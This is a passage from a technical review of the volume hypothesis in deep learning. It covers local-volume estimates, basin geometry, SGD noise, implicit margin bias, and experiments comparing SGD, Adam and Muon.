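A random walk through weight space takes days even for a small network. Measuring the region around a single trained network is much quicker. Scherlis and Belrose did this for a small language model in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They start from the trained weights and move in a straight line until the network's behaviour has changed by a set amount. The network's neighbourhood is all the points they can reach this way, in every direction.

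They measure the change in behaviour by the KL divergence, which is zero when two networks predict the same probabilities and grows as their predictions differ more. They usually limited this divergence to 0.01 nats, a small difference. They prefer limiting the divergence to limiting the loss because a network's predictions can change while its loss stays low.

Let $r(u)$ be the distance to the edge in direction *u*, and *n* the number of weights. The volume of the neighbourhood is

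$$V = \frac{s_n}{n}\;\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[r(u)^n\right],$$

where $s_n$ is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in *n* dimensions and the average runs over all directions. To estimate it, one picks directions at random, finds each distance by trial and error, and averages the *n*th powers. In practice, Scherlis and Belrose weight each point by the bell curve used to draw the starting weights. Otherwise the volume could be infinite. If a pixel is blank in every image, for example, its weights can change without limit and the answers stay the same. With this weighting, the result is the probability that random starting weights fall inside the neighbourhood.

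### Why the estimates are too small

The *n*th power makes the average very sensitive to the longest directions. In the smallest network, which has 4,810 weights, a direction 1% longer than another contributes about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> times as much to the average. Nearly all of the volume can therefore lie in directions so rare that a sample of 100 or even 3,000 misses them, much as a hundred lottery tickets would probably miss the jackpot that makes up most of the average payout. The estimate would be right on average over endless repetitions, but almost every individual estimate would be far too low.

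For example, take a neighbourhood shaped like a stretched ball, with half of its axes of length 1 and half of length 10. It has the same volume as a round ball of radius √10, or about 3.16. But in many dimensions a random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones limit the distance to the edge, so nearly every measured distance is about 1.41. With 4,810 weights, the volume estimate would be too small by a factor of about 10<sup>1,691</sup>.

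Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling flatter directions more often and then correcting for the uneven sampling. They can tell roughly which directions are flat from the running average of each weight's squared gradient, which Adam already keeps. This method raised the estimates far more than extra samples plausibly could have. The probability of overestimating by *m* orders of magnitude is at most 10<sup>−*m*</sup>, so a higher estimate is almost certainly a better one. Nobody knows how far the improved estimates still are from the true volumes.

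For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{10^{3.6\times10^{8}}},$$

or one in a 1 followed by 360 million zeros. This is roughly twelve factors of ten for each weight. It is the local volume of one trained network, so the probability of the function that the network computes must be larger. Reordering the units in a layer gives further copies of the neighbourhood, but they make little difference on this scale. A layer of 1,000 units has about 4 × 10<sup>2,567</sup> orderings, which would remove fewer than 3,000 of the 360 million zeros. Weight settings that compute the same function in a quite different way might add much more, and the method can't detect them.

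### Networks trained to generalise badly

Scherlis and Belrose also tested whether networks that generalise badly have smaller local volumes. They trained an image network with 3.4 million weights on small colour photographs, then trained a second, "poisoned" copy with an extra loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both networks fitted the ordinary training images, but the poisoned one did worse on new images and had a smaller local volume by the end of training. Its volume was smaller even when they measured the change in behaviour only on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved alike.

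For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger local volume. Its volume fell below the other network's at around 30,000 steps, when its performance on new images also became much worse. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the poison at first slowed learning. Local volume tends to shrink as a network learns, and in Pythia it shrank steadily after a rapid early drop. A large local volume can therefore mean that a network generalises well or that it hasn't learned much yet, so comparing local volumes is informative only for networks that fit the training data about equally well.

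Even then, this is weak support for the volume hypothesis. The experiment compares one neighbourhood of each kind, but the hypothesis is about the total volume of all such neighbourhoods. The two networks were also trained on different losses, so we can't tell from them which of several equally good fits ordinary training would find.

### More data and smaller neighbourhoods

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, removed the second of these difficulties by using only correctly labelled data. They trained networks on sets of 60 to all 60,000 MNIST training digits. They then measured each network's neighbourhood, counting a point as inside if its loss on the smallest set was below 0.1. A network trained on all the digits also fits those 60, so the loss on the smallest set does little to favour networks trained on few digits over those trained on many, or the reverse.

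The networks trained on 60 digits had much larger neighbourhoods than those trained on 60,000 but generalised far worse, with test accuracy of about 68% compared with 98%. Among networks that fit the 60 digits, larger local volume is therefore associated with being found by training, but not with generalising well. Fan and colleagues describe the better networks as needles in a haystack. These networks fit the small training set, but training on that set never finds them.

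More data changes which neighbourhoods are large. A network trained on few digits soon makes mistakes on added ones, and its neighbourhood shrinks to nothing. The neighbourhoods of the better networks also shrink, but more slowly, until they are the largest left. For several image tasks, the longest distance in any sampled direction followed

$$r_{\max} \propto D^{\alpha},$$

where *D* is the number of training examples. For a fully connected network on digits, α was about −0.18, so ten times as much data shortened the distance by about a third. In a network with 100,000 weights, this would reduce the volume by about 18,000 orders of magnitude. Adding wrongly labelled images shrank the neighbourhoods more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones.

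The pattern failed on two other tasks, a spiral of points and arithmetic with remainders. With enough data, the networks that training found on these tasks had smaller neighbourhoods than networks trained on still larger sets, though the differences were about as small as the variation between repeated runs. Fan and colleagues point out that many small neighbourhoods can have a larger total volume than a few big ones, as with function B in the example above. Their explanation may be right, but it makes the volume hypothesis hard to refute with local measurements, because a large neighbourhood supports the hypothesis and a small one may be one of many.

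A single number also doesn't show how the volume of low-loss solutions changes with distance from a trained network. Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, estimated this volume at each distance. They varied how thoroughly examples with different labels were mixed together, for instance by flipping some of the labels of 512 digits. Close to the trained network, the low-loss volume fell more sharply when the labels were more mixed. Farther out, it changed at nearly the same slow rate whatever the labels. How different two datasets look can therefore depend on the distance at which one measures.

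### From volume to the probability of training

Scherlis and Belrose give a formula for how volume relates to what training finds. Let *A* and *B* be two regions of weight space where the network fits the training data. Then

$$\frac{P_{\text{OPT}}(A)}{P_{\text{OPT}}(B)} = \frac{V(A)}{V(B)} \times \frac{d(A)}{d(B)}.$$

$V$ is the probability that the random starting weights fall in a region, and $d$ is the average density of trained networks there, relative to the density of starting weights. Before training, $d$ is 1 everywhere, so the volumes alone determine the ratio. If training sampled in exact proportion to volume, $d$ would still be the same for both regions after training.

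If *A* has 10<sup>1,000</sup> times the volume of *B*, training will almost always end in *A*, even if trained networks are 10<sup>50</sup> times as dense in *B*. If *A* has only ten times the volume, the same difference in density means that training will almost always end in *B*. Scherlis and Belrose therefore propose a weaker form of the volume hypothesis, in which the ratio of volumes only has to matter more than the ratio of densities.

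Their own measurements cover only the volumes. To test the formula, they suggest also measuring basins of attraction, which would give $P_{\text{OPT}}$ almost exactly.

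## Why gradient descent does not sample at random

Gradient descent differs from random sampling because the slope of the loss can lead more starting points to a function than its volume in parameter space would suggest, and because descent favours some points at the bottom of a loss valley over others. The two methods would still roughly agree if functions differed far more in volume than in how easily descent reaches them.

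### Where the slopes lead

Suppose a network has a single weight between 0 and 1. The training loss is zero in two ranges: 0.1 to 0.4, where the network computes function A, and 0.75 to 0.85, where it computes function B. A ridge in the loss separates them and peaks at 0.45.

A random draw that fits the data computes A with probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Gradient descent in small steps reaches A from any start below 0.45 and B from any start above it, so it finds A with probability 0.45. Moving the ridge would change only the probability for gradient descent.

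A's basin of attraction is 1.5 times as wide as A itself, and B's is 5.5 times as wide as B. These multiples account for the whole difference:

$$\frac{P_{\text{OPT}}(A)}{P_{\text{OPT}}(B)} = \frac{0.3}{0.1}\times\frac{1.5}{5.5} \approx 0.82 .$$

The multiples would matter little if volume varied by many more orders of magnitude than the multiples do. The same is true of the densities in Scherlis and Belrose's formula.

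The multiples are hard to measure because nobody can map a whole basin in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* estimates basin size from the curvature around trained solutions, on the grounds that a large basin often has a flat bottom. *The tentacles landscape* (Groisman, 2026) proves that local estimates can fail badly in a simpler system, a ring of oscillators in which each adjusts to its two neighbours. The ring settles into one of many stable patterns, which differ in how many full turns the phases make around the ring.

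With 100 oscillators, the largest ball that fits inside the basin around the ten-turn pattern has 80% of the radius of the ball around the no-turn pattern. In 99 dimensions, its volume is therefore only about one four-billionth as large. But according to Groisman's formula, the whole ten-turn basin is about 1/400 as large as the no-turn basin. Comparing the balls ranks the two basins correctly but underestimates the relative size of the ten-turn basin by a factor of about ten million. Nearly all of each basin lies far from its pattern, in long tentacles that pass between those of other basins. Researchers have suggested that neural networks have similar basins, but the proof covers only the oscillators.

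Basins can also be finely interleaved. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, trained about 500,000 networks and compared runs that started from almost identical weights. In a network with only four weights, they had to start two runs nearly four orders of magnitude closer together to halve the chance that the runs ended differently. In an image classifier trained with half of its labels corrupted, starting the runs closer together had no measurable effect on that chance across ten orders of magnitude.

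This makes individual runs unpredictable, but it doesn't by itself make $P_{\text{OPT}}$ differ from $P_B$. $P_{\text{OPT}}$ is an average over starting weights, and that average can match $P_B$ even when individual runs are unpredictable.

### Where the weights settle within a valley

Descent also changes how the weights are spread within a valley, as Scherlis and Belrose show for a quadratic loss. Suppose that a network has two weights and the loss

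$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x^2 + 10y^2\right),$$

so that the curvature is 1 along *x* and 10 along *y*. Each starting weight comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In very small steps, descent shrinks a weight by a factor of $e^{-ht}$, where *h* is the curvature in that direction and *t* is the number of steps times the learning rate. At *t* = 0.5, the standard deviations are 0.607 along *x* and 0.0067 along *y*.

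The Bayesian posterior at unit temperature multiplies the starting density by $e^{-L}$, a softer version of keeping only the weights that fit. Its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{1+h}$, or 0.707 along *x* and 0.302 along *y*. Descent squeezes the weights into a strip about 90 times as long as it is wide, compared with 2.3 times for the posterior. Stopping descent at a different time cannot make the two match, because descent reaches the posterior's width along *y* at *t* = 0.12 and along *x* at *t* = 0.35.

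None of this affects which function training finds if every point near the bottom computes the same function. But suppose the whole valley classifies the training set correctly, and the answer to some new input changes where *y* is more than 0.1 from the bottom. Only 26% of the posterior probability lies within that distance, whereas gradient descent almost always ends there.

Scherlis and Belrose therefore propose a version of the volume hypothesis that applies only between valleys. Under this version, training ends in each valley in proportion to the share of starting weights that the valley's low-loss region contains, but can follow any distribution within the valley. They also suggest why adaptive optimisers such as Adam often generalise worse than plain SGD. By rescaling their steps, these optimisers may behave partly as if they were moving through function space instead of weight space,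 which would reduce the advantage of functions with a large volume.

### Even and uneven noise

Langevin dynamics would, in principle, correct both the choice between valleys and the spread within them. It adds random noise of equal strength in every direction to each step of gradient descent:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla U(\theta) + \sqrt{2\eta T}\;\xi .$$

Here *U* is the training loss plus a term for the bell curve of the starting weights, which pulls the weights towards zero. The vector ξ is a fresh draw from a standard bell curve, and the temperature *T* sets the strength of the noise. If the steps are small and the run is long enough, the weights end up with a density proportional to $e^{-U/T}$. At *T* = 1, this density is the posterior in the two-weight example.

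The noise in SGD comes from the random choice of training examples and tends to be stronger in steeper directions. The table shows what would happen in the two-weight valley if the noise's variance were proportional to the curvature.

| | Standard deviation along *x* (curvature 1) | Standard deviation along *y* (curvature 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 1 | 1 |
| Descent without noise, *t* = 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.0067 |
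| Posterior | 0.707 | 0.302 |
| Even noise, long run | 0.707 | 0.302 |
| Noise proportional to curvature, long run | 0.707 | 0.953 |

Uneven noise can thus spread the weights more widely in the steep direction than in the flat one, whereas the posterior is wider in the flat direction. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019) also mentions that this could happen. In its simulation on a quadratic loss, noise that was equal in every direction produced the correct bell curve.

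The noise in SGD also depends on where the weights are. If a network reproduces every training output exactly, the gradient for each example is zero, so the batches do not differ and there is no noise. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, analysed networks that only multiply matrices. Under simplifying assumptions about the weights, they derived that SGD ends at the same point as noiseless descent in each direction they tracked, instead of continuing to sample. When they added noise to the labels, the final distribution came close to the equilibrium form $e^{-U/T}$. With cross-entropy loss, the noise fades after the network fits the data perfectly but does not quite reach zero.

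*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) exactly solves a case where SGD's long-run distribution lies entirely on a line in weight space. The posterior gives some probability to every region, so the KL divergence between the two distributions, the usual measure of how far apart they are, is infinite. SGD's weights therefore can't be used as posterior samples in that model. The result is weaker evidence about functions, because points on the line might compute each function about as often as points drawn from the whole space.

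Even with noise, training can take a very long time to match random sampling. In the one-weight example, low-temperature Langevin dynamics would eventually spend about 75% of its time at A, as random sampling predicts. But it first has to cross the ridge repeatedly, and the waiting time grows roughly as $e^{\Delta/T}$, where Δ is the height of the ridge. With Δ = 1 and *T* = 0.02, this factor is about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>. Until then, the proportions stay near the 45% and 55% that the slopes determine. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) makes the same point about the order of limits. Taking the noise to zero before taking the time to infinity gives noiseless descent, while the reverse order gives the posterior.

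Real loss surfaces also have minima that are completely flat in some directions. *From Global to Local* (2025) shows that a linear network with more than one layer violates conditions used to prove that Langevin sampling converges. Hennick and De Baerdemacker also observed the slow spreading their theory describes when they tracked the weights of small networks late in SGD training. If distance grew as the fourth root of time, for example, moving twice as far would take 16 times as long, compared with four times for a random walk.

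Noise can nevertheless move training closer to random sampling once the network fits the data. For example, the loss $x^2y^4$ is zero along both axes. At a distance of 1 from the origin, it stays below 0.0001 within 0.1 of the *x*-axis but only within 0.01 of the *y*-axis, so the *x*-axis has more low-loss volume around it. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies such cases with weak, even noise. The analysis indicates that weights starting on the *y*-axis drift to the origin, pass onto the *x*-axis and remain there. Larsson has not yet proved that the actual process converges to this behaviour, and the theory does not cover ReLU networks or uneven noise. Still, such drift may be one reason why function probabilities moved closer to $P_B$ when Mingard and colleagues kept training after the first perfect fit.

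Noise may matter little in other settings. Corlouer and colleagues cite experiments on convolutional networks and transformers trained on each example only once. Switching from high to low noise during training led to the same solution as low noise throughout. In such training, any departure from random sampling would have to come mainly from the slopes.

### A preference for wide margins

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that when gradient descent trains a single unit on two classes that a plane can separate, the direction of the weights converges to the maximum-margin solution. This is the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The size of the weights keeps growing, since larger scores always lower the loss a little further. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable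 Data* (2018), the final direction doesn't depend on the starting weights, or on the step size if it is small enough.

A small example shows how gradient descent differs from random sampling. Take a unit with two inputs and no offset, which outputs yes when the angle between its weights and the input is less than 90°. Two training examples, both labelled yes, lie at 60° and 120°, equally far from the origin. Any weight direction between 30° and 150° classifies both correctly, and random sampling draws evenly from this range. A new input at 170° gets a yes when the weights point above 80°, which happens in 58% of random samples. Gradient descent converges to 90°, so given enough time it always produces a unit that outputs yes.

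Moving the example at 120° three times as far from the origin doesn't change which weight directions fit the training data perfectly, or the volume of either function, so random sampling still gives yes 58% of the time. But only the nearer example now limits the margin, and the direction with the largest margin becomes 60°. Gradient descent therefore always gives no, the less probable answer under random sampling.

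The preferred direction also depends on the optimiser. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) describe a result for linear classifiers in which Adam maximises a margin that measures the size of the weights by the largest one, instead of by the sum of their squares. In the second version of the example, the direction is about 49° for Adam and 60° for gradient descent, so gradient descent would answer yes to a new input at 145° and Adam would answer no. Adam's direction can also depend on the batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) proves that, on some specially constructed datasets, Adam converges to the same solution as gradient descent if it sees one example at a time.

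Gronich and Vardi extend the margin results for Adam and Muon, a newer optimiser, to a class of smooth multilayer networks, assuming that the direction of the weights converges. They prove only that the final direction satisfies the local conditions for a maximum margin. Several directions may satisfy these conditions, and the starting weights can still determine which one training reaches.

The preference also develops slowly. The gap to the maximum-margin direction shrinks as 1/log *t*, so halving it requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly increasing the size of the weights while slowly rotating them. A network that stops at its first perfect fit may still be far from the maximum margin, so this preference matters more in long training runs than in most of the experiments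 by Mingard and colleagues.

### How far the RNA analogy holds

Mingard and colleagues compare training with the arrival of the frequent in RNA evolution, but not every part of the comparison holds.

Mutations are undirected, but gradient steps depend on the loss from the start of training. Even if two functions have the same loss, the slopes leading to them can differ. This weakens the prediction, because the RNA argument assumes an undirected search.

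Evolution and gradient descent both search locally. In RNA, Schaper and Louis found that this can make even common shapes hard to reach. Locality is less of a problem for networks in one respect, because $P_{\text{OPT}}$ averages over many independent random starts, whereas an evolving population starts from one inherited shape. Locality alone therefore doesn't invalidate the prediction, as long as the effects of different starts roughly cancel out.

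The two searches also differ in how long they stay with what they find. An RNA population drifts across the neutral set of its current shape, and *The Ascent of the Abundant* points out that common shapes are hard to leave as well as easy to find, because few mutations lead away from them. A network that stops training at its first perfect fit doesn't spend extra time in large regions this way. This doesn't weaken the arrival argument, but it removes a second reason to expect functions with large volumes.

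Networks that keep training have a closer counterpart in RNA. *Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology* describes how large populations with high mutation rates gather at genotypes where most mutations do no harm. Small populations with low mutation rates don't show this effect. Noise can similarly move a trained network towards flatter regions of the loss landscape, but this similarity only concerns what happens after a solution has appeared.

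The biggest difference is in what determines the discovery time. For RNA, it is inversely proportional to how often mutations produce a shape. For a two-layer linear network, Corlouer and colleagues give the standard formula for how much of a feature the network has learned by time *t*:

$$w(t) = \frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{w_0}-1\right)e^{-2st}} .$$

Here *s* is the strength of the feature in the function that generates the data, and $w_0$ is its small starting value in the network. If $w_0$ is 0.001, the network has learned half of a feature with strength 2 by *t* = 1.9, and half of one with strength 1 by *t* = 3.5. The formula doesn't include the share of weight settings that contain each feature. Training could therefore find a function with a large volume late if the slope towards it is gentle.

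This seriously weakens the RNA argument as an explanation of why training matches sampling, although it doesn't show that the two must differ. Volume and slope may be correlated in practice, for instance if simple functions both occupy a large volume and capture the strongest patterns in the data. But that would depend on the particular networks and data, and the way RNA evolves doesn't guarantee it.

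### When volume would outweigh the details

Mingard and colleagues make the strongest reply, which is that none of these effects matters much if volumes differ by enough orders of magnitude. Such differences can be very large in the RNA map, where the most and least common shapes at length 100 differ in frequency by more than 50 orders of magnitude, according to *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*.

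*Why Deep Learning Generalizes* (2022) explains how small differences in width can produce differences of this size. If one basin is two thirds as wide as another in every direction, their volumes differ by a factor of 1.5<sup>*n*</sup> in *n* dimensions. In 100 dimensions, the factor is already about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

The reply holds only if functions differ much more in volume than in $P_{\text{OPT}}(f|S)/P_B(f|S)$, the factor by which training favours a function beyond its volume. Having many dimensions doesn't ensure this, because the effects of the search can also compound across dimensions. Suppose one function's region is 1% wider than another's in each of 10,000 directions, so its volume is about 10<sup>43</sup> times as large. If, relative to its region, its basin is 0.5% narrower than the other's in each direction, training still favours it by a factor of about 10<sup>21</sup>.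 If the basin is 1.1% narrower, training favours the other function.

For the common functions in the main digit experiment, this factor was typically between 0.1 and 10. Counting trained networks can't measure it for functions too rare to appear among them, and the reply holds only if differences in volume dominate for those rare functions.

The functions that fit must also be few enough, or differ enough in volume, that a modest preference can't add up across them. This condition seems to have failed when Mingard and colleagues randomised a fifth of the training labels.

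Even when both conditions hold, the reply does not account for a full match between the two probabilities. It can explain why training rarely finds a function with 50 errors on 100 test images, if such a function is dozens of orders of magnitude less probable than one with no errors. But in the simplified calculation for the digit experiment, a function with one error was only about 61 times less probable than the function with none. If training favoured the one-error function by a factor of 100, it would find that function more often than the one with no errors, however widely the volumes of the other functions varied.

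## Experiments that change the optimiser or the starting weights

If the map from weights to functions alone determines which of several equally good fits training finds, changing the optimiser should hardly matter, because the random-sampling posterior $P_B(f|S)$ doesn't depend on the optimiser. Changing the distribution of the starting weights should matter only as far as it changes the prior $P(f)$. Experimenters can test both predictions by changing either the optimiser or the starting weights and keeping the rest of the training set-up fixed.

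### Starting from larger weights

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained 6,250 ResNet-9s on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. A ResNet-9 is a convolutional network with residual connections, and theirs had about 6.6 million weights. They trained one network for every combination of 25 scalings of the usual random starting weights (by factors from 0.1 to 2.5), five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds. Every run made 300 passes through 40,000 images, with a learning rate that started at 0.001, which is low for SGD.

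Larger weights changed the prior in the tanh networks of Mingard, Rees and colleagues, but they should change it much less in the ResNet-9 that Das and colleagues trained. ResNet-9 uses batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard spread and so largely cancels a change in the size of the weights. Das and colleagues point out that rescaling the weights can leave the function nearly unchanged while greatly altering the optimisation, so their experiment comes close to testing the effect of the optimisation alone.

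Larger starting weights change the search because each early step turns the weight vector less. If doubling a layer's weights leaves the function the same, the gradient is halved. An SGD step is then half as long and the weight vector twice as long, so the step changes the vector's direction by only a quarter as much. Increasing the scale factor from 0.1 to 2.5, a 25-fold increase, therefore makes the first SGD steps turn the weights 625 times less. Adam divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, which cancels the effect of the smaller gradient and leaves a factor of 25.

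With batches of 128, SGD fitted about 99.5% or more of the training images at every scale of the starting weights, but its test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Test accuracy at the best and worst scales differed by only 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for its variant AdamW and 4.0 for Muon.

These test figures come from the point in each run where loss on a separate validation set was lowest. The next table instead gives validation accuracy at the end of training, after the networks in every row had reached 99.5% accuracy on the training images. Momentum, in the second row, means each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps.

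| Optimiser, batches of 128 | Smallest starting weights | Largest starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 85.6% | 61.2% |
| SGD with momentum | 88.6% | 67.1% |
| Adam | 88.5% | 86.3% |
| AdamW | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| Muon | 88.6% | 85.9% |

The map can't explain the differences in the last column, since the network, the data and the starting distribution are the same in every row. Remaining differences in cross-entropy loss may explain some of them. Even 58.6% is far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so the result is consistent with the view that the map explains why networks generalise at all.

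Deeper networks, by contrast, had trouble fitting the training data. At the largest scale, a 56-layer ResNet trained with SGD in batches of 128 classified only 61% of its training images correctly. Its test accuracy of 47% therefore reflects this failure to fit the data more than which of the possible fits SGD found.

### How training forgets its starting scale

Das and colleagues extended training with slow SGD to 5,000 passes, once per setting, and the gap between scales hardly changed. The gap disappeared with a well-tuned recipe that used a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay, randomly altered copies of the images and batches of 128. With this recipe, SGD reached 94.2% after 200 passes from both the smallest and the largest starting weights, the only two scales they tried with it.

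They explain the difference with a network of two weights, *u* and *v*, that has to learn $uv = 1$. If gradient descent takes very small steps, $u^2$ and $v^2$ change at the same rate, so

$$D = u^2 - v^2$$

stays constant. From *u* = 1 and *v* = 6, descent ends near *u* = 0.17 and *v* = 5.9. From equal positive weights it ends at *u* = *v* = 1. Both end points compute the same function, but the weights still reflect where they started.

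Real training can change *D* in several ways, each with its own time scale:

$$T_{\text{SGD}} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_k \eta_k^2, \qquad T_{\text{decay}} = \lambda\sum_k \eta_k, \qquad T_{\text{adapt}} = \sum_k \eta_k .$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step *k*, *b* is the batch size and λ is the strength of the weight decay. SGD's batch noise changes *D* only in proportion to the square of the learning rate. Weight decay shrinks *D* steadily, by a total factor of about $e^{-2T_{\text{decay}}}$. Adam gives each weight its own step size, which can change *D* in direct proportion to the learning rate. After 300 passes at a learning rate of 0.001 with batches of 128, $T_{\text{SGD}}$ is about 0.0007, while $T_{\text{adapt}}$ is about 94.

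The table applies the first formula to the runs of plain SGD without weight decay. It does not account for how the learning rate gradually decreases in the 300-pass runs.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Passes | $T_{\text{SGD}}$ | Gap in test accuracy between best and worst scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 points |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.05 | 22.8 |
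| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.07 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.8 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 |

The gap stays large until $T_{\text{SGD}}$ exceeds about 1, which explains why 5,000 slow passes reduced it so little. Weight decay follows a similar pattern. With batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, the gap was 17.4 points when $T_{\text{decay}}$ was 0.94, and 0.9 points when it was 4.7. The last row of the table is weaker evidence than the others because those networks fitted only 91% of the training images on average.

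Das and colleagues treat the formulas as a way to organise their results, not as a theorem about real networks. The two-weight model shows how weights can retain a trace of their starting size, but its final function is the same for every value of *D*, so it can't explain why larger starting weights led to worse accuracy.

### What this means for a prediction from the prior

The prior at initialisation poorly predicts what training finds when the outcome of training still depends on the scale of the starting weights. In slow SGD, distributions of starting weights with nearly the same prior over functions led to test accuracies more than 26 points apart.

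If weight decay sets the size of the weights regardless of their starting size, the distribution of the starting weights may no longer be the right one for calculating $P_B$. Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from regularising effects that build up during training, not from the map at initialisation.

Their evidence doesn't quite support that conclusion. The map stays the same throughout training, and a method that sampled perfectly from the posterior would also be unaffected by its starting weights. They varied only the starting scale and did not estimate $P_B$. The networks that ended up unaffected by their starting scale might therefore still match random sampling, perhaps with a prior that reflects the weight decay.

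### Simple rules under SGD and Adam

Accuracy alone doesn't show what kind of function an optimiser tends to find. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) built tasks where a network can use either a simple rule or a more complex one. In the first, a two-layer ReLU network separates two classes of points in a plane. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent.

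With unlimited data and a simplified loss, gradient descent with tiny steps provably learns the vertical line. A simplified Adam, which uses only the sign of each component of the gradient, learns a bent boundary. The horizontal position carries the stronger signal, so it dominates the steps of gradient descent, but using only the signs makes the vertical steps just as large. With 5,000 points and ordinary training, Adam's accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher at a similar training loss.

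The difference was much larger in a task with handwritten digits. Every 0 had a red patch in the corner, and every 1 or 2 had a green one, so a network could fit the training images using either the digit's shape or the patch's colour. Vasudeva and colleagues swapped the colours in the test images. Networks trained with Adam still got 86% right, while those trained with SGD got 66.6%. The SGD networks' answers agreed with those of a linear model on 95.5% of the test images, and the Adam networks' answers on 84%.

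A third task placed a digit above a photograph of a car or a truck. The vehicle always determined the correct label, while the digit matched the label in 95% of cases. On the hardest group of test images, accuracy was 0.8% for SGD and 14.2% for Adam. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised these figures to 71.0% and 84.7%, which suggests that Adam's hidden layers had learned more about the vehicles. But unlike the colour rule, which fits the training data as well as its alternative, the digit rule gets some training labels wrong.

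The optimiser is responsible for these differences, since both methods trained the same kind of network on the same data. The differences don't show which optimiser is closer to random sampling, because Vasudeva and colleagues didn't measure how much weight space the two kinds of rule occupy.

### Muon and features of different strengths

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found cases where SGD's preference for simple solutions helps. Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix and adjusts each update so that it is equally strong in all the directions it contains. In a two-layer linear network that starts from very small weights, gradient descent learns strong features first. A simplified Muon learns them all at the same rate:

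$$w(t) = \min(t^2, s),$$

where *s* is the strength of the feature and *w* is how much of it the network has learned. At *t* = 1, the network has learned all of a feature with strength 1 but only half of one with strength 2. The weaker feature is therefore complete first, the reverse of the order under gradient descent.

One experiment compared SGD with Muon on handwritten digits with one added pixel, whose position gave away the correct answer. On images without the added pixel, SGD's best accuracy was higher than Muon's when the pixel had been faint during training, and lower when it had been bright. SGD first learns whichever feature is stronger, which was the digit when the pixel was faint and the pixel when it was bright. The data therefore help determine which optimiser does better once a shortcut is removed, so Adam's advantage over SGD in the coloured-patch task need not hold for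 other tasks.

In another task, a linear network received the numbers 1 to 4 in seven different formats and had to produce a fixed output for each number through one of seven output channels. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of format and channel. SGD and the simplified Muon both fitted these perfectly, but only the SGD network also gave the correct outputs for the other 35. SGD had found a shared representation with about four dimensions, one for each number, while Muon's solution was closer to separate memorised pairings.

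Dragutinović and colleagues saw something similar in a small transformer that learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers. With a skip of 2, for example, the sequence runs 1, 3, 5, 7 and back to 1. Training included forward skips of 1, 2 and 3 but backward skips of only 1 and 3. Models trained with SGD handled the missing backward skip of 2 nearly as well as the forward one, while those trained with Muon did poorly. Presenting the data in a helpful order did not fix this, but making the weights learn in sequence helped.

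### Do adaptive methods undo the map's bias?

Scherlis and Belrose suggest in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that adaptive optimisers reduce the advantage of functions with a large volume, which could connect these results with the map. They describe natural gradient descent as the extreme case. It measures a step by how much the step changes the network's outputs instead of its weights, and they expect it to reduce the loss quickly but generalise badly. Adam would lie between natural gradient descent and SGD. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks flat regions, would lie on the other side of SGD, where it would reduce the loss more slowly but generalise better.

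The weaker preference of Adam and Muon for simple solutions is consistent with this account. The expected loss of accuracy appears less consistently, because a preference for simple rules helps only if the simple rule is right. In the coloured-patch task the simple rule was wrong, and Adam did better. In Das and colleagues' experiments, Adam beat slow SGD but reached only about 89% accuracy, compared with 94.2% for the tuned SGD recipe. That comparison is uneven, since the SGD runs used weight decay and the Adam runs did not. Adaptive methods also differ considerably from one another, as they did in Mingard and colleagues' digit experiments.

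A simpler explanation does not involve volume. Adam and Muon even out the speeds at which a network learns strong and weak features, and this alone could change which solution it finds. To test directly whether adaptive methods partly undo the map's bias, researchers could train networks with both kinds of optimiser from the same starting weights and compare the volumes of the functions they learn. If adaptive methods do have this effect, Adam's functions should tend to have smaller volumes.

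### Parity rules

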